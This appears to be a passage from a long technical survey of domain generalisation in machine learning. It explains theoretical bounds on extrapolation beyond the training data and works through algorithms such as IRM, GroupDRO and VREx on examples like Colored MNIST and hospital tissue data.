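The models have the same training loss but give opposite answers on the new kind of input. They would make identical predictions on test data that contained only the two familiar inputs in new proportions, so the initial weights can matter only outside the subspace spanned by the training inputs. Pretraining is one way to supply initial weights, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed the theorem to explain when pretraining helps.

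The labels include exceptions so that the second assumption holds. If $(1,0)$ were always $+$ and $(-1,0)$ always $-$, the loss would keep falling as $w_1$ grew and would never reach a minimum.

The theorem understates how much the data leave undetermined, because a subspace is larger than the support of the training data. The input $(5,0)$ is far from both training inputs but lies on the same line, and both models give it a score of 5.49. They agree because both are linear, but the data contain no evidence that the true relation stays linear that far out.

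Many developers also add a penalty on large weights during training. In this example, a penalty would shrink the second weight to zero whatever its starting value, so the two models would agree. But the penalty, rather than the training data, would be the reason they treat the second feature as irrelevant. The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because training changes their features as well as the weights on them.

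### A bound on the error in a new domain

Theorists have tried to bound how much worse a model can do in a new domain. A well-known bound, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, comes from domain adaptation and dates from 2006. It holds for every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h) \le \text{err}_{\text{train}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

$$D = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|P_{\text{train}}(h\ne h') - P_{\text{test}}(h\ne h')\big|$$

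$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h)+\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h)\big]$$

The divergence $D$ measures how much more often two classifiers from the class can disagree in one domain than in the other. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error over both domains that a single classifier in the class can achieve. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class performs well in both domains.

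The bound is vacuous in the red pixel example. Suppose the class contains both "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour", the "cat" rule is always right, and the pixel is yellow in every test photograph. Both rules have a training error of zero, and $\lambda$ is zero because the "cat" rule makes no mistakes in training or in the test. But the two rules never disagree in training and always disagree in the test, so $D$ is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. It can't be made tighter, because it has to cover every classifier in the class, and the XOR rule is wrong on every test photograph.

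More generally, the bound becomes vacuous when the class is rich enough to tell the two domains apart completely, even if only by superficial differences. Aaronson and colleagues judge that domains of practical interest are almost never similar enough for the bound to be useful. Domain generalisation also provides neither the unlabelled test inputs needed to estimate $D$ nor the test labels needed to estimate $\lambda$.

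### Full support and gaps in it

In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems that clearly show the difference between in-support and out-of-support learning. They consider an infinite list of possible inputs, such as all finite strings of text, and a class of yes-or-no rules, one of which is true. The learner receives labelled examples drawn from a distribution $Q$ and is tested on inputs drawn from a distribution $P$.

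In the first theorem, the class is finite and $Q$ gives every input positive probability. For any desired accuracy and confidence, there is then a sample size that suffices whichever rule is true. Any two rules in the class disagree on some input, and $Q$ gives that input positive probability. Since there are only finitely many pairs of rules, a large enough sample will very probably contain, for every pair, an input on which the two rules disagree.

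The second theorem applies when the class has at least three rules and $P$ gives every input positive probability. Yang and colleagues show that there is then a training distribution $Q$, with infinitely many inputs in its support, on which every learner can fail. However many examples a learner receives, there is some rule in the class for which the learner's error exceeds a fixed amount at least half the time.

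The proof uses three yes-or-no rules. On any input, at least two of them must give the same answer, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Let $Q$ produce only those inputs. The learner then receives the same data whichever of the two rules is true. The rules differ somewhere in the test distribution, and any prediction the learner makes there is wrong for one of them. Two rules would not be enough, because they might be exact opposites, and then a single example would show which is true.

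The contrast is less stark in practice than in the theorems. Full support helps little if the inputs that distinguish two rules are very rare. If they make up one in a million training examples, it takes about three million examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The second theorem uses a training distribution chosen to hide the difference between two rules, so it shows that learning can fail outside the support, not that it usually does.

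Yang and colleagues also discuss cases in which the answers on a limited set of inputs determine the answers on all others. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Earlier work showed that the answers on all strings up to length $2q-2$ identify any automaton with at most $q$ states. So if we know that a rule needs no more than five states, its answers on strings of up to eight symbols determine its answers on strings of any length.

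This guarantee depends on which strings the learner has seen as well as on the class of rules. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any class with more than two rules and any number $M$, there are $M$ training inputs from which no learner can recover every rule in the class. A result about training on short strings and testing on long ones therefore doesn't carry over to training on easy problems and testing on hard ones, even for the same model.

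### Why this is not the no-free-lunch theorem

The argument so far resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible labellings of the inputs. The usual answer is that real problems are not arbitrary. Most possible labellings are noise, and if we make a mild assumption, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar labels, some algorithms do better than others.

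Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, argue that such mild assumptions don't solve the problem of extrapolation, because it arises with only two candidates, both of them smooth and plausible. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most $\varepsilon$. The learner has $n$ observations of one of them, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and must decide which it is. For at least one of the two functions, the probability of deciding correctly is no higher than

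$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The limit applies to any method that uses only data from the training range, including cross-validation (training on part of the data and scoring on the rest).

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the limit is 60% for 100 observations, where guessing would give 50%, and 99% for 10,000. Enough data from inside the range can therefore separate the two functions if they differ there at all. If they differ only outside the range, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any amount of data from inside it, so only observations from outside the range can help.

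### A game in which ordinary training is optimal

One theoretical result seems more encouraging for ordinary training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, describe a game with $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner chooses a model with parameters $\beta_t$, and an adversary then chooses a test domain, in which the model's risk is $f_t(\beta_t)$. The learner can use that domain when choosing later models. The measure of failure is the regret, which compares the learner's total risk with that of the best single model in hindsight:

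$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta_t) - \min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta)$$

The adversary builds each test domain by combining a fixed set of known domains with distributions $p_e$, using weights $\lambda_e$ that add up to 1:

$$p_\lambda(x,y) = \sum_e \lambda_e\, p_e(x,y)$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues call it interpolation when no weight is negative, which means the test domain is an ordinary mixture. They prove that in this case, if ERM is retrained each round on all the domains so far, its regret grows only as fast as $\log T$. No algorithm can guarantee slower growth unless a single model is already the best one for every domain. ERM's rate is therefore minimax-optimal, meaning the best possible in the worst case.

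Extrapolation here follows the definition in the 2020 work on risk extrapolation (REx), which allows slightly negative weights on the training domains. If the adversary can react to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round falls to zero. If the adversary must fix its whole sequence in advance, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$. A version of ERM that adds random noise to the training objective achieves this rate, but the computation is NP-hard.

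However, neither version of the game gives any weight to inputs outside the joint support of the known domains. An input with zero probability in every known domain also has zero probability in any weighted sum of them, even if some weights are negative. Suppose one kind of tissue makes up 10% of the patches from one hospital and 30% from another. With weights of 1.2 and −0.2, its share becomes 12% − 6% = 6%, which is below its share at either hospital. But a stain that neither hospital uses still has a share of zero. A kind of tissue found only in the second hospital would get a negative share, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues treat the combination as a reweighting of risks rather than a real distribution.

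The game therefore covers only in-support shifts, including some in which frequencies move beyond their observed range. The result that ERM is optimal in the game doesn't apply to inputs that none of the known domains can produce. The proofs also require the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which can hold for linear models but does not hold for neural networks.

### Assuming that few features matter

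Extrapolation is possible if we assume enough about the true rule. For Aaronson and colleagues, the assumption is sparsity, which means that the rule depends on only a few of the available features. Suppose there are $n$ features, the true rule uses at most $k$ of them, and the learner considers only rules that use at most $k$. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of rules on $k$ features, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a sample of size

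$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant, is large enough that every such rule that fits it perfectly has an error of at most $\epsilon$. This holds in the test domain too, provided that the features used by the true rule or by the learned rule have the same joint distribution there as in training. All other features may change in any way. A second theorem relaxes the condition, so that the relevant features only need to overlap sufficiently, at the price of a larger sample.

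Sparsity turns an out-of-support shift into an in-support one by relying only on the relevant features. A photograph with a yellow pixel may be unlike any training image, but its relevant features have values seen in training. If those features take new values, the theorems give no guarantee.

The condition has to include the features of the learned rule because of cases like the XOR rule. If we describe each photograph by two features, the animal and the pixel's colour, a limit of one feature excludes the XOR rule, but with a limit of two a learner might choose it. The guarantee wouldn't cover that choice because the pixel changes. A real network also receives pixels, not a ready-made feature for "cat". Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by extending the theorems to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs, so that the result doesn't rely on one choice of coordinates.

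They illustrate the idea with census data. A logistic regression over 711 columns was trained on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested on data from Texas. It had a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and when the penalty was weaker, the model used more columns. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes.

| Columns with non-zero weights | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
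|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the model went from using 102 columns to 702, its accuracy in California hardly changed, while its accuracy in Texas fell by more than nine points. Someone choosing the penalty with Californian data alone would have had almost no reason to prefer the sparser model. It's less clear that the loss of sparsity caused the fall in Texas. Most of the fall happened when the model was already using over 600 columns, and a weaker penalty also allows larger weights, which may have contributed.

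A developer can check only part of the theorem's condition. With unlabelled test inputs, they can compare the features that the learned rule uses, but nobody knows for certain which features the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues did not verify the condition in their experiment, because they compared the two states one feature at a time and the theorem concerns the joint distribution.

### Choosing features that fix the form of the function

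A stronger assumption is that we know roughly what kind of function to look for. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on values of $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. In that range a polynomial of degree nine follows the sine curve to within about 1%, but beyond it the polynomial grows without bound while the sine keeps oscillating. They tested the models between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, scoring each one against both the sine and the polynomial.

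| Model | Training data | Error within the range | Error beyond it, if the sine is true | Error beyond it, if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network given $x$ | Sine | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Neural network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | Sine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Sparse polynomial fit | Polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

The two networks have the same architecture and fit the training range equally well, but only the second is accurate outside it. Its features repeat every $2\pi$, so each test input has the same features as some training input, and the network doesn't have to extrapolate. The features help only because the true function is periodic. If the true function had been the polynomial, the same network would have been wrong by about 100%.

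The experiment used no noise, so the data were in principle enough to distinguish the sine from the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on choosing between two functions doesn't apply to this experiment. The network's failure shows that training may not find the right continuation even when the data contain enough information to identify it.

Aguilar and colleagues found the same pattern with real planets. According to Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from the star and the star's mass. They trained on 1,881 planets less than half the Earth-Sun distance from their stars, and tested on 481 planets farther out. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets and recovered the exponents of Kepler's law almost exactly. A neural network given the raw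 values had an error of 79.0%. Giving the network the logarithms reduced this only to 60.9%, because its predictions did not have to continue in a straight line beyond the training data. The ‌features and the type of model must both suit the true function.

For images, nobody can write down the true function, but a weaker assumption of the same sort may be enough. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network from scratch on tissue patches from three of the Camelyon17 hospitals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one, was 0.998 on patches from the training hospitals and 0.754 on those from a new hospital. They then converted every patch to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, and the AUC at the new hospital rose to 0.984.

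This result supports the assumption that stain colour is irrelevant to the diagnosis. It doesn't show that the physical model was needed, since simply standardising the colour channels of each patch gave an AUC of 0.987. Applying an arbitrary fixed change of colours lowered the AUC to 0.631. Pathologists' existing knowledge that stains differ between hospitals also helped, but there is no such knowledge to build in for a shift that nobody has anticipated.

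A developer can test such an assumption with data from just beyond the training range. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues chose between periodic features, two sets of polynomial features and the raw input for data from a sine function. When they scored the candidates on a narrow strip outside the training range, they chose the periodic features every time. When they used cross-validation within the range, they chose the periodic features in 81% of trials and polynomial features in the rest. With several domains, the closest equivalent to such a strip is a training domain held back for validation. The test works only if the candidates already differ on the held-back data, and it can't detect a change that begins farther out.

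Nearly correct assumptions can also harm performance. In another experiment, the target was periodic in several variables. Features with the frequency wrong by 10% raised the error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258, even though their error within the range, 0.004, was lower than with the correct frequency. A model given the right features for only some of four interacting variables did worse than one with no special features.

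### Assuming a very smooth function

Sparsity and well-chosen features mostly avoid extrapolation by making new inputs resemble the training data. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove guarantees for test inputs that are new in every relevant sense, including test sets entirely outside the range of the training data. They assume that the function is holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex numbers and is differentiable there. The values of such a function on even a short interval determine it everywhere it is defined.

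In practice this isn't enough, because the learner has only a finite sample, and a tiny error within the training range can become enormous outside it. Adcock and colleagues therefore need to control how smooth the function is. They study functions of infinitely many variables, with training inputs drawn uniformly from the box in which each variable lies between −1 and 1. The test inputs may lie anywhere in a larger box, where each variable runs from $-\omega$ to $\omega$. A sequence of numbers $b_1, b_2, \dots$ describes the function's smoothness, with smaller values for variables in which it is smoother, and a constant $\varepsilon$ limits how far the box can grow. If the $b_i$ shrink fast enough, the condition is

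$$\big(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1}-1\big)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon, \qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}$$

where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the $m$ training examples contain no noise, then with high probability the largest error anywhere in the bigger box is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p}$$

With $p = 1/2$, the bound falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$. Extending the box by 10% in every direction ($\omega = 1.1$) then requires the $b_i$ to sum to less than $0.36\,\varepsilon$. Doubling it in every direction requires a sum below $0.02\,\varepsilon$, so the function must be far smoother. Adcock and colleagues also allow a different limit for each variable, and these limits can grow without bound from one variable to the next if the function becomes smooth enough in the later variables.

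This is a much stronger guarantee than most bounds for new domains can give. Those bounds typically add a fixed penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, so they don't guarantee that the error outside the training range will approach zero, even with unlimited data. In Adcock and colleagues' experiments, the error kept falling as the training set grew, although the distributions were far apart. The tasks included predicting the weight of an aircraft wing and the solutions of the equations of fluid flow.

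Training data can't confirm that a function is holomorphic. Some functions can be differentiated any number of times and are zero throughout the training box, but start to rise just outside it. They are not holomorphic, but no observation from inside the box can distinguish them from the function that is zero everywhere, which is holomorphic. The evidence has to come from theory. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations, including several that describe heat and diffusion, depend holomorphically on the equations' parameters. No comparable theory describes how the label of a photograph depends on its style or its country of origin.

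The theorem also covers neural networks, but only families of networks built for the purpose, and it assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss. It doesn't apply to an ordinary network trained in the usual way.

### Assuming that new inputs combine known parts

A new input may also be a new combination of familiar parts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a language model and a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by some 54,500 facts. Two facts can combine into a longer one. For example, if Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss, then Morrathis Voidstrider governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

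The researchers divided the facts among simulated experts, each of whom knew one small part of the world. The model trained on all the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts for which one expert knew both halves. The test questions combined facts from two different experts, so none of these combinations had appeared in training.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition under which a learner should be able to answer such questions. They compare two ways of fitting the combined facts in the training data. The learner could memorise each one separately, or it could store the single facts and look up two of them in turn. The second solution also works for new combinations. If the learner always prefers the solution that takes less storage, it will choose the second one when

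$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa$$

where $|D|$ is the number of combined facts in training, $|F|$ is the number of single facts, and $\kappa$ is a fixed cost for doing two lookups instead of one.

With 80,000 combined facts and 54,500 single ones, the condition holds unless the second lookup takes more capacity than storing about 25,000 facts. Yet the model, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts. It had learned almost all of the single facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined facts in training, as expected from the argument. But the model evidently didn't switch completely to the simpler solution, so the assumed preference for simplicity describes it only roughly.

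This assumption is easier to test than smoothness, because a developer can leave some combinations of known parts out of the training data and check whether the model gets them right. Such a test can't show what the model will do with a part that is absent from the training data.

When Abreu and colleagues trained the model to name the intermediate entity before giving its answer, accuracy rose above 60%. Writing out that step splits the question into two facts, both of which were in the training data.

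## How the algorithms use several training domains, and where they break down

Pooled ERM ignores which domain each training example came from. Domain generalisation algorithms use that information to look for relations that hold in every training domain. Many of them divide a neural network into a featuriser $\phi$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier $w$, which predicts the label from those numbers. Training then minimises the total risk plus a penalty for some difference between the domains:

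$$\sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\phi) + \lambda\cdot\text{penalty}$$

Here $R_e$ is the risk in training domain $e$, and the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$. The algorithms differ mainly in which difference they penalise.

### Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset, Colored MNIST, on which comparing domains clearly helps. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule that reads every shape correctly is right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour agreed with the final label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

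Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two pieces of information, the class its shape suggests and the class its colour suggests. This lets them calculate the best pooled predictor exactly. Suppose the shape suggests 5–9 and the colour suggests 0–4. In the pooled training data the shape is right 75% of the time and the colour 85%, and they err independently, so the probability that the label is 5–9 is

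$$\frac{0.75\times 0.15}{0.75\times 0.15+0.25\times 0.85}\approx 0.35$$

Pooled ERM therefore predicts 0–4, but in the test domain an image of this kind has a 96% chance of being labelled 5–9. Pooled ERM follows the colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so its accuracy equals that of a rule that uses only colour.

| Rule | Training domain with 90% agreement | Training domain with 80% agreement | Test domain |
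|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Best pooled ERM | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Real networks came close to these figures. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test domain, while a network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test domain. The training data contain a reason to prefer shape, because only the colour rule's accuracy differs between the two training domains, but pooling the data hides this difference.

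### Matching the distributions of features

One family of algorithms tries to give the features the same distribution in every training domain. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares their means $\mu_i$ and covariance matrices $C_i$:

$$\text{penalty}=\sum_{i<j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|C_i-C_j\|^2$$

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) can also detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. If $z$ and $z'$ come from one domain and $u$ and $u'$ from another, the penalty is

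$$\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,u)$$

which is large when examples resemble others from their own domain more than those from the other domain. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second classifier to guess the domain from the features, and trains the featuriser to make those guesses fail.

All three assume that the features useful for prediction have the same distribution in every domain. This is false if class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose 80% of the photographs from one camera trap show deer, but only 20% of those from another. If the features have identical distributions at both cameras, the classifier must label the same share of photographs as deer at both, so its average error across the two cameras is at least 30%.

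Matching distributions may also fail to remove a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red in both training domains, so colour by itself has the same distribution in each. C-DANN, a variant of DANN, does penalise colour because it compares the features within each class. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that such methods could solve Colored MNIST as well as their own, but add that these methods would fail if the mix of digits within a class changed between domains, because the shapes would then have different distributions too.

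### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), lets the distribution of the features change. It assumes instead that the average label for given feature values is the same in every domain. The classifier that is best in one domain is then also best in the others, which leads to a problem on two levels:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

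Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each domain again after every change to the featuriser. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the featuriser's output as the prediction, multiplies it by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of each domain's risk with respect to $w$:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_e R_e(\phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\cdot\phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

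A zero slope means that making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the risk in that domain.

In the simplified Colored MNIST, let the label, shape and colour each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best pooled predictor that uses only colour is then $0.7$ times the colour. In the 90% domain its slope is

$$0.7^2-0.7\times0.8=-0.07$$

where 0.8 is the average product of colour and label. In the 80% domain that average is 0.6, and the slope is $+0.07$. The predictor is too cautious in one domain and too confident in the other. The slopes cancel in the pooled data, but their squares add up to 0.0098. The best predictor that uses only shape, $0.5$ times the shape, has a slope of zero in both domains.

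The colour predictor has a total training loss of 0.51, against 0.75 for the shape predictor, so the penalty has to offset a difference of 0.24. The shape predictor has the lower penalised loss of the two only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5.

In their experiment with real networks, Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain with IRM, fairly close to the greyscale network. But the result depended on unusual settings. *Fishr* (2021) reports that a random search over 50 trials led to a $\lambda$ of about 91,257, introduced after 190 warm-up steps. Kamath and colleagues point out that the search also used accuracy in the test domain. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original version worked only if the penalty rose roughly between steps 200 and 300. It worked more consistently with batch normalisation, which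 rescales a network's internal values during training.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to another coloured-digit task. IRM did no better than ERM with either of two ways of dividing the training data into domains, although a greyscale network solved the task perfectly.

### Equalising the risks or minimising the worst one

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest risk among the training domains:

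$$\min_f\max_e R_e(f)$$

GroupDRO protects against any new mixture of the training domains, but not against a domain more extreme than all of them. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule's worst training error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%, so GroupDRO learns the colour rule, as ERM does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst training risk amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training risks. The colour rule has the lower error in both training domains, so its weighted average is lower than the shape rule's under any weighting.

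VREx (variance risk extrapolation), the simpler of two methods in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises differences between the risks:

$$\min_f\sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\text{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

The colour rule's errors of 10% and 20% have a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule's equal errors have zero variance. If error rates are used as the risks, the shape rule has the lower penalised risk once $\beta$ exceeds 80. The paper's other method minimises the worst weighted sum of the risks and allows some negative weights. Weights of 1.5 on the 80% domain and −0.5 on the 90% domain give the colour rule a weighted error of 25%, the same as the shape rule. With any larger extrapolation in that direction, the shape rule is better.

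VREx assumes that a good predictor does about equally well in every domain, which fails if some domains are harder than others. Suppose the best possible error is 2% at a hospital with sharp slides and 10% at one with blurred slides. A model can then remove the penalty only by doing worse on the sharp slides. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that VREx can't distinguish a badly fitted domain from a noisy one, and that IRM has the advantage there.

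Large networks also cause a problem because they can fit every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues showed this for GroupDRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They divided the training data into groups by label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land backgrounds. A network with no training loss has no loss in the worst group either, so GroupDRO has nothing left to improve. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group. In the table, strong regularisation means a much larger penalty on the weights than usual, or stopping training early.

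| Dataset | ERM, usual training | GroupDRO, usual training | ERM, stopped early | GroupDRO, stopped early | GroupDRO, large weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% | – |

Once the networks could no longer fit all the training data, GroupDRO did far better than ERM. Every group occurs in the training data, so these are gains under subpopulation shift. Networks that fit all the training data are also a problem for VREx and IRM, because zero loss in every training domain means equal risks and zero slopes.

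### Simulated shifts and mixed examples

MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalization) uses some training domains to imitate the test. At each step it divides the training domains into two groups, with losses $F$ and $G$, and minimises

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The second term is the loss on the held-back domains after one trial step of training on the others. If the step size $\alpha$ is small, this is approximately

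$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

so MLDG favours parameters at which a step that helps one group of domains also helps the other. It assumes that the training domains differ from one another in much the same way as the test domain differs from them. In Colored MNIST they don't. A step towards using colour helps in both training domains, so MLDG does not discourage it, whereas the link with colour reverses only in the test domain.

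Mixup creates new training examples by averaging pairs of examples from different domains, together with their labels:

$$\tilde x=ax_i+(1-a)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=ay_i+(1-a)y_j$$

with $a$ chosen at random between 0 and 1. It assumes that the right prediction changes steadily from one example to the other. Averaging patches from two hospitals can produce intermediate stains, but not a stain darker than both.

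Other augmentation methods change the training images in ways that shouldn't affect the label, such as cropping or recolouring them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) describes a more drastic method that passes images through an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) while randomly altering the network's internal values. The results look like distorted versions of the originals.

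Augmentation can produce inputs outside the support of the original data, which a penalty can't do, but the developer has to know which changes are harmless. For example, turning Colored MNIST grey would remove the spurious feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out using such knowledge on artificial datasets because it reveals the solution. They allow it on natural images, where they give every algorithm, including ERM, the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

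### What success on Colored MNIST can show

Every combination of shape and colour in the Colored MNIST test set also occurs in training. Images whose shape and colour suggest different classes make up 32.5% of the training data and 70% of the test data. The shift is therefore in-support, whereas in most domain generalisation datasets it is out-of-support. An algorithm that succeeds on Colored MNIST has learned to ignore colour, a feature present in training, which is a different task from recognising a tumour in tissue with a stain that was absent from training.

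Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the relation between image and label changes with the domain in Colored MNIST, while in their other six datasets the images change but the correct way to label them probably doesn't. If that relation is the same in every domain, IRM's constraint excludes very little. A featuriser that passes on the whole image already satisfies it, so *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues that IRM is unlikely to improve on ERM in such cases.

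Arjovsky and colleagues anticipate much of this in a dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. The students explain that IRM relies on the classifier being linear for inputs outside the joint support of the training domains, so that a relation found in the training data might continue beyond them. They also expect ERM to do well when people label images by looking at them, because the labels then follow nearly the same rule everywhere.

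Zhang and colleagues' results fit this view. They tested eight algorithms on hospital data, sometimes adding an artificial spurious correlation, and found small gains over ERM only when that correlation was strong.

### Too few training domains, or too distant a test domain

Even for spurious correlations, IRM may need many training domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every domain and $d_e$ others, the environmental features, do not. All features follow normal distributions, and the learner has unlimited data from $E$ training domains. If the inputs are a linear function of the features, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features if and only if

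$$E>d_e$$

With fewer domains, some combination of environmental features can look invariant. Suppose two such features each have a variance of 1, and their averages for tumour patches are $(2,1)$ at one hospital and $(1,3)$ at another. The averages for normal patches have the opposite signs. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but twice the first plus the second has an average of 5 for tumours at both hospitals. IRM can't distinguish this combination from a truly invariant feature. At a third hospital, where the tumour averages are $(-1,-1)$, the combination would have an average of $-3$ for tumours, so its relation to the label would be reversed.

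The combination also carries extra information about the training labels, so a predictor that uses it has a lower training risk than one that relies only on the invariant features, and IRM will select the predictor with the lower risk. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so the guarantee would cover at most two environmental features, but hospitals very likely differ in more than two ways.

More domains don't solve the problem if the inputs depend on the features in a non-linear way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training domains and all the features elsewhere. It differs from the ideal predictor on at most a fraction

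$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

of the training data, where $\epsilon>1$ sets how large a region counts as near. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon=2$, that is fewer than four examples in a million. The IRM penalty is smaller still, of the order of $p^2$. In a test domain far enough from all the training domains, the same predictor behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the environmental features' link with the label is also strongly reversed there, its error can exceed 97%.

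This theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Still, the predictor's existence means that a low penalty is no evidence of invariance far from the training domains, where ERM most needs improvement. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to VREx and several similar objectives.

### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a problem with the practical penalty that doesn't depend on the number of domains. They changed the simplified Colored MNIST so that shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Colour does so 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain, so shape is now the better predictor even in training.

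Let $a$ be the strength of the prediction when shape and colour agree and $b$ its strength when they disagree, with the sign always following the shape. The slope in the IRM penalty is then zero in every domain only if

$$0.9a^2+0.1b^2=0.9a-0.1b$$

$$0.8(b^2-a^2)=b-a$$

The second equation holds if $a=b$, which means the prediction ignores colour, but it also holds if $a+b=1.25$. Together with the first equation, $a+b=1.25$ allows $a\approx0.96$ and $b\approx0.29$, a predictor that is far less confident when the colour disagrees. Its practical penalty is zero, but it relies on colour more than ERM does.

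| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, 80% domain | Loss, 75% domain | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
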